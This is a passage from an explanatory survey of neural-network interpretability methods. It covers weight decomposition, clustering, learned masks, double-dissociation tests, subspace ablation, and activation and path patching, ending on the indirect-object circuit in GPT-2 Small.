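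VPD also seems to avoid the feature splitting seen in larger dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above). Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57.0% for per-layer transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 entries.

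The pieces are less stable across random seeds. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece to the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions the pieces write, 0.52 for those they read, and 0.28 for whole pieces. Transcoders with the usual training scored 0.81. Researchers should therefore check a finding about one piece on a second run. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, which would explain the differences between runs but make it harder to speak of *the* components of a network.

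### Pieces that span attention heads

A layer's query and key matrices contain the weights of all its heads, so a single piece can extend over several. In the second layer of the model, none of the query or key pieces belonged to one head alone. That isn't enough to show that the heads share a computation, but VPD also divides the attention scores themselves. If a query piece reads direction v and writes a, and a key piece reads w and writes b, then the score for attending from a position with vector x to one with vector y is a sum over all pairs of pieces:

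score = Σ (v·x)(a·b)(w·y)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Each head uses its own section of a and b. The model also rotates these vectors according to the distance between the two positions, so a pair can favour nearby tokens or distant ones.

One pair, a query piece and a key piece, favoured the most recent tokens in several heads. The two pieces were needed at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query pieces had no visible effect. The same query piece also worked with a second key piece, which responded to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The head that most consistently attended to the previous token took part in both functions, so ablating it would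 have disrupted both but left part of each intact in other heads.

Another query piece was active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it was usually necessary only after "it", "there" or "here". After "she", the piece was just as active, but no key piece matched it, so it had little effect on attention. A piece's activity on an input is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences the output.

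### Predicting pronouns and closing brackets

To study single predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and re-estimated their importances, asking only which pieces the model needed to predict one token. They then used gradients to trace how those pieces affected each other.

After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The analysis kept 150 pieces and found two main pathways. One carried information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other detected the verb and made a pronoun more likely. Ablating the last piece of the gender pathway in the full model changed the top prediction to "his".

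When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis without random or adversarial ablations, only six pieces remained, almost exactly the main ones in these two pathways. With everything else off, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But an adversarial choice of which other pieces to leave on reduced it to less than 0.0005. They explain that the six pieces can produce "her" but cannot suppress the pathways that lead to other words. Much of the longer list may therefore consist of pieces that suppress rival predictions, which a search for the smallest sufficient set would have missed. But 150 pieces may be too many, since the list can include a piece that matters only under some contrived combination of ablations.

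The model predicted "his" after "The prince lost", and a similar analysis also found six pieces sufficient for that prediction. These six still predicted "his" when given the sentence about the princess. This suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun by default, unless evidence of a female subject overrides it.

The second case was the text "< u , v >", in which the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Ablating two MLP pieces one at a time reduced this to 0.158 and 0.243, and ablating both together reduced it to 0.046. The probability went to other closing marks, such as ")", so the model still predicted a closing mark, but not the right kind. Information moved from the opening bracket in stages. Second-layer attention copied some of it, which helped form a third-layer query for an opening mark.

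This case also directly tests the two kinds of ablation. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket to 0.015. With all supposedly unneeded pieces switched off, the same removal left the probability at about 1. With the adversarial choice of pieces, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result. Switching off everything outside a small set can therefore make an essential component look unnecessary.

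### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has one function, changing its writing direction should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found a piece in the third layer's MLP that responded to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o".

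The edit worked, but a small correction to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, achieved the same success rate with fewer side effects, both on neighbouring tokens and across the dataset. When trained on only ten examples, the correction still had fewer side effects on neighbouring tokens, but not across the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it alone, so the result shows what is possible in a favourable case rather than how well a typical edit would work.

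### Modularity as an assumption

VPD assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Its penalties favour decompositions of this kind, so finding one does not prove that the network is modular. The assumption could still prove wrong, since a network that used all its mechanisms on every input should need a large share of the pieces or lose most of its accuracy without them. The figure of 205 pieces per token is therefore some evidence that the network is divided, though the rise in loss weakens it. Running VPD on an untrained network of the same design would help to show how much of the sparsity comes from the method.

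Each piece is not necessarily a module, either. In the bracket example, ablating a single attention output piece in the last layer essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because that piece sets the typical size of the activations that many later pieces take as input. A piece's importance indicates whether the model needs it for a given input. To call the piece a module, a researcher would also have to ablate it across many inputs and find that the harm was mostly confined to one function.

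It's unclear how well the method will work on larger models. The model tested is tiny by current standards, and decomposing it took a lot of compute. The transformer that estimates the importances has eight layers, each 2,048 numbers wide. That works out to roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model itself has.

Grouping the pieces into larger components is a separate step. Bushnaq and colleagues start with every piece in its own group and merge groups to reduce the cost

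Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of groups, *sᵢ* is how many tokens need group *i*, and *rᵢ* is the number of rank-one pieces in that group. Merging two groups helps when the model often needs both, since only one group has to be named, but it hurts when the model needs only one, since both must be included. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, merging two equally common pieces is worthwhile if each is needed at more than about 60% of the tokens that need the other. A higher α requires more overlap, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. They mostly interpreted the pieces one at a time. Their grouping method compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss that a query piece and a key piece work together from different positions in the text.

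## Testing whether a network divides into modules

Neurons, features and weight components are only candidate modules, so researchers must test whether they, or groups of them, have separate functions. Clustering the weights takes the least compute but gives the weakest evidence, because it doesn't take into account what the network does. Learned masks give better evidence because they are trained to pick out the weights that a particular task needs. The best evidence comes from ablating two groups in turn and comparing which functions each ablation impairs.

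### Clustering the weights

Clustering treats a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. A good cluster has strong edges inside it and weak edges to the rest of the network. The usual measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that lead out of cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the strengths of the edges at every neuron in the cluster, so it counts each internal edge twice. Each term in the n-cut is therefore the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, and a low n-cut means the clusters are well separated.

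For example, suppose two clusters each have internal edges with a total strength of 9, and the edges between the clusters have a total strength of 2. A cluster's volume counts its internal edges twice, so each volume is 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the total strength were 5 inside each cluster and 10 between them, the volumes would still be 20, but the n-cut would be 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0.

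Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long in practice, so researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each neuron a set of coordinates, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

Uneven weights will produce some clusters by chance, so an n-cut is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserved each layer's distribution of weights, including the number of zeros. The networks were small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, a pruning phase set 90% of their weights to zero.

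A pruned network often had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies, meaning it was more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same weights. How often this happened depended on the images and on whether training used dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step. The shares in the table are average n-cuts divided by four, the number of clusters.

| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all their shuffles | Share of a cluster's connection strength leading outside | Same share after shuffling |
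|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | no | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| MNIST (digits) | yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | no | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | no | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

The differences are mostly reliable but small. Even in the most modular group, 43% of the average cluster's connection strength goes outside the cluster, and the 2020 paper describes its networks as still rather monolithic.

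The same paper trained networks on random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. The paper concludes that modularity is a by-product of learning or memorisation. But random labels contain no subtasks to divide among modules, so clusters this distinct can evidently form without any meaningful division of labour.

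*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to larger networks, using 12 clusters instead of four. Six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. Results for smaller convolutional networks were mixed. Pruning didn't make the smallest more clusterable relative to shuffles, and a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was typically clusterable in this sense only with both dropout and pruning.

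Clustering also uses the absolute values of weights, so it treats a weight that excites a neuron the same as one that suppresses it, which is a drawback when looking for competing components. The method suits networks in which each layer connects only to the next. In a transformer, the residual stream links each component to all later ones, so it is less clear which connections to count as edges in the graph.

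### Why structure says little about function

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what such clusters do by dividing them by layer and ablating each part. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important. Among the ImageNet classifiers, the average cluster also mattered more than a random group in VGG-16, but slightly less in ResNet-18.

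The damage from ablating a cluster was rarely specific to particular classes of image. In VGG-16, it was spread more evenly across classes than the damage from ablating a random group of neurons. The clusters might still have separate functions that class accuracy doesn't measure. Hod and colleagues found that a single artificial image could usually excite all the neurons in a cluster more strongly than those in a random group, which suggests that a cluster's neurons respond to related features.

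If structural clusters are only loosely related to function, how separate must two parts be before they specialise? In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built recurrent networks, which carry activity from one time step to the next. Each network had two halves of 100 neurons, and they controlled what fraction *p* of the possible connections between the halves existed. Each half received one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could specialise in its own digit because it only had to tell the other half whether that digit was odd or even.

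They measured structural modularity by Q, the share of connections that lie within the halves minus the share expected by chance. For these networks,

Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

This measure is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when no connections join the halves. They then measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digit each half could identify, learned a mask for each digit and counted how many of the selected weights lay in each half, and checked how closely each half's activity depended on each digit.

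Specialisation began to rise on the readout and activity measures only when Q exceeded 0.49, where *p* is about 0.01 (100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction). The mask measure began to rise at a lower Q, but rose little until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could therefore have almost no specialisation.

At a Q of 0.35, 15% of each half's connections lead to the other half, and at 0.49 1% do. In the pruned image classifiers, that share was 43% or more. The comparison is rough, because those networks had four clusters rather than two, and stronger connections count for more in their shares. Still, the gap is so large that the 2020 clusters are poor evidence of separate functions. The threshold may be lower for other tasks. Béna and Goodman point out that their halves needed to exchange only one bit, which might explain why they specialised only when so few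 connections joined them.

During training, Filan and colleagues penalized some of the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering, which made a small digit classifier more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. They also assigned neurons to groups before training, then weakened the initial weights between groups and strengthened those within them. Both methods make the graph easier to divide, but researchers need another test to tell whether the resulting clusters have separate functions.

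### Learned weight masks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules by choosing a task and learning a mask over the weights of a trained network. They froze the weights, then learned which ones the mask could set to zero without losing the network's ability to do the task. For a network that both adds and multiplies, they found the weights needed for addition by training a mask on addition examples alone.

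Each weight *i* has an adjustable number *lᵢ*, and the mask keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. The procedure samples masks at random, runs the masked network on the task, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

task loss + α Σ lᵢ

The second term favours removing weights that the task doesn't need, and α sets how strongly. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. It can only keep or remove a weight, because rescaling weights might change the function the network performs.

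Csordás and colleagues used such masks to look for two properties. A network shows *specialisation* if it uses different weights for different functions. It shows *reuse* if it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. They measured the overlap between two masks in two ways:

IoU = weights in both masks / weights in at least one mask

IoMin = weights in both masks / weights in the smaller mask

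Suppose the mask for addition keeps 100 weights, the mask for multiplication keeps 400, and they share 80. IoU is 80/420, or 0.19, which suggests two mostly separate modules. But IoMin is 80/100, or 0.80, because multiplication uses 80 of the 100 weights that addition uses. Nobody knows how much overlap to expect in a given case, so Csordás and colleagues relied mainly on how accuracy changed when they removed weights.

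The test of specialisation used networks that add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), with the same input and output neurons for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which indicates some specialisation. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the masks' IoU could have been at most 0.26, even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used. A feedforward network with the addition mask tended to add the numbers even when given a multiplication problem. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

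To test whether networks reuse modules, Csordás and colleagues trained them to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A network could learn one adder and use it for both sums. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights that one of the sums needs. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
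| Feedforward | Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those needed for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. Weight sharing seemed to depend more on whether two operations had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network would have to bring both pairs to one place in the same format, but the weights that move information also transform it.

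Two modules can therefore do the same job for different data. A researcher who found these two adders by ablation could correctly conclude that they are separate, but not that they compute different things.

Csordás and colleagues also found some specialisation in image classifiers by training masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others changed little, so some weights seem to serve a single class. When airplanes were left out, the masked network classified many of them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

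Training a mask can create a function the network had not learned, as well as find one it had. Béna and Goodman note that masks can pick out accurate subnetworks even from networks with random weights. They checked that their own masks worked much better on trained networks, and any study of this kind needs the same comparison. Masking also switches off all the weights outside the subnetwork, which can make an essential component look unnecessary, as in the closing-bracket example from parameter decomposition. Removing the selected weights and keeping the rest, as in the addition table, avoids this problem but gives a clear answer only when the two functions use entirely different weights.

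### Circuits for related tasks

The duplicated adders raise the question of whether a transformer reuses parts when its tasks are closely related. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with about 58 million weights to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "repeat" returns it twice, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "reverse" reverses the order.

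One method learns a mask for each operation over individual activations in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, rather than over weights. The mask replaces each activation it leaves out with that activation's average over examples of the operation. Training makes the masked model's predictions match the full model's while keeping as few activations as possible. In small transformers compiled from known programs, the method recovered exactly the right neurons.

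The table gives the accuracy of four of the resulting circuits on each other's tasks.

| Circuit for | Copy | Repeat | Swap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 16% | 10% |
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 21% | 12% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 94% | 27% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 1% | 96% |

Copying a string twice would repeat it, but the circuit for copying cannot repeat. The circuit for repeating can also copy, so it might contain a copying mechanism along with something that starts a second pass.

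However, the averages used for ablation could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose one activation signals that the current task is copying. It has the same value in every copying example, so the mask can leave it out of the circuit and replace it with its average without changing the output. Mondorf and colleagues kept the averages from copying when they tested the copying circuit on other tasks. The model would therefore still receive the signal to copy, and we could learn little about the circuit itself from its failure to repeat.

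They also report considerable overlap between the circuits of similar operations. When they used set operations to combine circuits, the resulting subnetworks could account for behaviour on tasks that the original circuits did not cover. The overlap need not conflict with the duplicated adders, because the string operations all share the same inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues found the most sharing under that condition.

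### Double dissociation

The strongest test is to ablate two components in turn and measure both functions each time. Here are invented accuracies for two heads from the earlier examples, A (subject agreement) and Q (open quotation marks).

| Model | Verb agreement | Closing quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 93% |
| A ablated | 58% | 91% |
| Q ablated | 92% | 55% |

Ablating A harms agreement and almost nothing else. This result alone is a single dissociation, and it might only mean that agreement is the more fragile of the two functions and suffers first from any damage to the model. The last row rules this out, because ablating Q harms the other function much more than agreement, which makes the two rows together a double dissociation.

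Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, summarise such a table in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the drops in accuracy on the two intended functions, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the drops on the functions that should have been unaffected. The index is strict because it subtracts the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one. In the example, the intended drops are 0.37 and 0.38 and the unintended ones are 0.02 and 0.03, so the index is 0.37 − 0.03 = 0.34. If ablating Q had also reduced agreement to 60%, the larger unintended drop would be 0.35 and the index would be 0.02.

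A perfect dissociation can score below 1 because a model that has lost a function can still guess correctly, half the time if the task offers two choices. With two such tasks and intact accuracies of 95% and 93%, complete loss of both functions without side effects would give an index of 0.43. Researchers should therefore report accuracies and chance levels along with the index.

Researchers should choose the components on one set of examples and measure the damage from ablating them on another. Otherwise, a search over many components could find two that happen to dissociate on the examples used. Ablating random groups of the same size shows how much damage to expect from any ablation.

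### Modules that don't line up with neurons

A network can fail this test when researchers ablate neurons and pass it when they ablate other directions in the activations. Saha and colleagues built a series of tests around this possibility. They multiply the activation vector *h* by a matrix *T* (they call it *Q*) and divide the result into three blocks, one for each function and one for everything else:

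z = Th = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

To ablate function A, they set z_A to zero, multiply by the inverse of *T* to return to the original coordinates, and let the network continue. They allow *T* progressively more freedom:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- An orthogonal transformation rotates the space and preserves all lengths and angles.
- An invertible transformation can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit.

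Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose *a* is the signal for one function and *b* the signal for another.

| Activations of the two neurons | Least flexible transformation that separates *a* from *b* |
|---|---|
| (a, b) | Permutation |
| (a + b, a − b) | Orthogonal |
| (a + b, b) | Invertible |

In the second row, each neuron carries both signals, so ablating either neuron harms both functions. But *a* lies along the direction (1, 1) and *b* along (1, −1), which are at right angles, so a rotation can give each signal its own axis. In the third row, *a* lies along (1, 0) and *b* along (1, 1). These are only 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can place them on separate axes, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives (a, b).

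Saha and colleagues applied these tests to recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. They trained each transformation so that a linear readout could get the answers to one task from z_A and to the other from z_B. They then ablated each block at every time step on new trials.

The main comparison was between two tasks with no obvious computation in common. In one, the network responds in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, and others used tanh, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs. Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lack modules, because few of their neurons specialise. Saha and colleagues counted a neuron as specialised if its activity varied at least three times as much in one task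 as in the other. By this standard, 74% of neurons were specialised in the softplus networks, but only 30% in the tanh networks.

| How the activations were divided | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, according to specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal transformation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh networks therefore have separable functions, but researchers who ablate neurons will miss them. Every orthogonal transformation is invertible, so an invertible transformation should never do worse than an orthogonal one. The lower softplus score shows that the training procedure doesn't always find the best division.

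A transformation with this much freedom might create a dissociation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues checked this on two pairs of tasks that should share a computation. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and in the other, with and without a distracting second input. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 for either pair.

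A second set of checks used networks that receive coloured, moving stimuli and output either the colour or the direction of motion, depending on a cue. Neither neurons nor rotations separated the two functions in these networks, but invertible transformations did.

| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
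| The rest | 72% | 72% |

Across ten such networks, the average index was 0.261. The highest index one could expect from complete loss of both functions is about 0.37, because guessing would be right half the time. The average index was 0.010 when Saha and colleagues trained the transformation on shuffled answers, and random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001. The transformation's flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

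The last row of the table shows that the two blocks don't contain everything the tasks need. Ablating the rest of the network harms both tasks about equally, so it seems to hold information that both tasks use, or redundant copies of it.

An invertible transformation also makes ablation results harder to interpret. If the directions for two functions are only 10 degrees apart, removing one can leave an activation vector almost six times as long as the original. The network might then fail because such activations never occurred in training, rather than because it has lost a function. Saha and colleagues limit the ratio between the transformation's greatest and smallest stretch, which prevents the directions from getting too close together. A rotation is the safer choice when it separates two functions nearly as well.

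### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in pretrained models, but they didn't measure how ablating those subspaces changed the models' behaviour. For image models, they redrew each photograph in the styles of many paintings. They trained the transformation to place images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in the other.

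They then tested each block by retrieval. For every image in a new set, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in the style block and counted how many shared its style. They divided the average by the corresponding figure for the content block, so that a ratio of 1 means the style block has no advantage. The content ratio works the same way in reverse. These are the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer:

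| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

When the labels were shuffled during training, the ratios stayed close to 1. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but no transformation isolated style well in the ResNet family.

Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning in language models, using paraphrases and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, they compared a syntax block and a meaning block by how often each block's nearest neighbour was of the right kind. With a permutation, the two blocks did equally well. With an invertible transformation, the meaning block was 95% less accurate than the syntax block at finding a sentence with the same structure. The syntax block was 79% less accurate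 than the meaning block at finding a paraphrase.

The paper's abstract describes content and style, and syntax and meaning, as dissociating "under subspace ablation". But retrieval only shows that a block contains information, which the model may not use. For example, in the networks that judge colour and motion, Saha and colleagues found a single direction in the activations from which they could predict the strength of the motion fairly accurately, and another for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

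Ablation has shown separate functions in language models, but these were broader than syntax and meaning, such as the four domains that Han and colleagues compared. Their result does not rule out syntax and meaning sharing neurons, since both belong to the language domain. To test whether a model processes the two separately, researchers would have to remove each block while the model is running. If it does, removing the syntax block should make its sentences ungrammatical but leave their meaning recognisable, and removing the meaning block should do the reverse.

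## Isolating a circuit by intervention

Probes have the same limitation as the retrieval tests for syntax and meaning. Barez and colleagues report that probing studies found many kinds of information in networks between 2016 and 2019, but Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that detecting information in a layer doesn't explain how the model uses it. A linear probe succeeds whenever a linear rule can pick out the information, even if no later component does. In "The keys to the cabinet", the residual stream at "cabinet" starts from a vector specific to that word. A probe could probably learn to tell from this vector whether the word has three syllables, but the choice between "are" and "is" doesn't depend on that.

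To find out what a model uses, researchers change an activation and see how the output changes. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a contrasting input that changes it.
2. Choose a metric for the behaviour.
3. Patch activations from one run into another to find the components that matter.
4. Trace the connections between those components.
5. Run the resulting circuit alone, with everything else ablated.

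The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main competing answer is "John", the subject. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still compare methods on this task.

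### The contrasting input and the metric

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. It can only find components that behave differently on the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it represents the language. Both comparisons would miss a component that only signals that the next word is a place, because it behaves the same way on all three prompts.

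One contrasting input for the sentence about Mary and John replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses the correct answer. Wang and colleagues instead used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that identifies the subject.

The logit difference is a good metric because it isn't affected by a component that raises the logits of all names equally. Probabilities can mislead by making the same contribution look far more important in one case than in another. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −5 to −3 raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.7% to 4.7%, while raising it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. Accuracy is worse, because it changes only when the top answer does. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but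 recommend computing several metrics and checking each answer's logit separately.

### One patch in numbers

*PatchLens* (2026) describes a patching experiment as three forward passes. Here is one with invented numbers:

- On the clean sentence, in which John gives the drink, the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") is 3.5. The researcher stores all the activations.
- On the corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink, it is −1.5.
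- The researcher runs the corrupted sentence again, but replaces one head's output at the last word with the stored value. All later components recompute, and the logit difference is 2.0.

The patch has moved the logit difference most of the way back to its clean value:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.5) / (3.5 + 1.5) = 70%

This doesn't mean that the head alone accounts for 70% of the effect. Its output may depend on earlier heads, and patching it also restores their contribution, so the recoveries of several heads can add up to more than 100%. A patch can also raise the recovery score by causing damage. If it merely destroyed the model's preference between the two names, the logit difference would rise from −1.5 to 0, which counts as 30% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives, and checking the logits separately helps to catch them.

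Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, and tests whether the clean activations are necessary to maintain it. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose a later component responds to two heads:

| The later component needs | Restoring one head in the corrupted run | Corrupting one head in the clean run |
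|---|---|---|
| Both heads | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either head | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Denoising one head at a time would miss both heads in the first row, and noising one at a time would miss both in the second, so it makes sense to try both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving on to smaller components.

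### Zero, mean and resampled values

Ablation is a form of patching in which the replacement doesn't have to come from a matched input. Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input (resampling). Suppose the output can be summarised as one number, and a later component adds half of it to the logit difference. If the output is 12 on the original sentence, 10 on average, and 7 on a resampled sentence, then replacing it with zero lowers the logit difference by 6, using the average lowers it by 1, and resampling lowers it by 2.5.

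| Replacement | New value | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6.0 |
| Mean | 10 | −1.0 |
| Resampled | 7 | −2.5 |

Zero ablation makes this component look six times as important as mean ablation does. Most of the difference comes from a constant output of about 10, which later components may rely on. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for this reason and because it gave noisy results.

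Mean ablation leaves in place any signal that is constant across the averaged inputs, as in the copying circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, to remove the signal that a name is repeated. The mean can also be a value that the component never outputs, such as 0 for a component that outputs 5 and −5 equally often. Resampling uses a value that the component does output, but the result depends on which input the researcher draws, so it needs to be averaged over many draws.

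### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head can affect every later component, so it doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. *Path patching* isolates one connection. To measure how a sender head directly affects a receiver, Wang and colleagues used four forward passes:

1. Run the original sentence and store its activations.
2. Run the contrasting sentence and store its activations.
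3. Run the original sentence with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the contrasting sentence. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original sentence again, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in the logit difference in the last run measures how important the connection is. The receiver can be the final residual stream or a head's query, key or value input (the value input supplies the information the head copies). Fixing the other heads removes effects that pass through them on the way to the receiver, but effects through MLPs remain.

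Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At the last word, only a few heads in the final layers had large direct effects on the logits. Three of them, the name movers, attended mostly to "Mary" and copied what they attended to. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

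They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found four. Patching these connections made the name movers pay more attention to "John", so these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) normally direct attention away from that name. Repeating the search on the inputs of each new group produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. The counts below include three heads that Wang and colleagues describe as fuzzier versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads.

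| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Provide a similar signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Direct the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
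| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

The negative name movers, which counteract the name movers, and the backups, which compensate when name movers are disabled, both make it harder to measure any one head's importance.

Patching can also separate two signals within the same heads. The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the name "John", or away from the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences that reversed one or both signals.

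| Signals reversed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.55 |
| Name | 1.77 |
| Position | −0.99 |
| Both | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", so position has more influence than the name. The results are close to 2.31p + 0.99n, where *p* and *n* are each 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. The two signals therefore contribute almost independently.

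### Running the circuit alone

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

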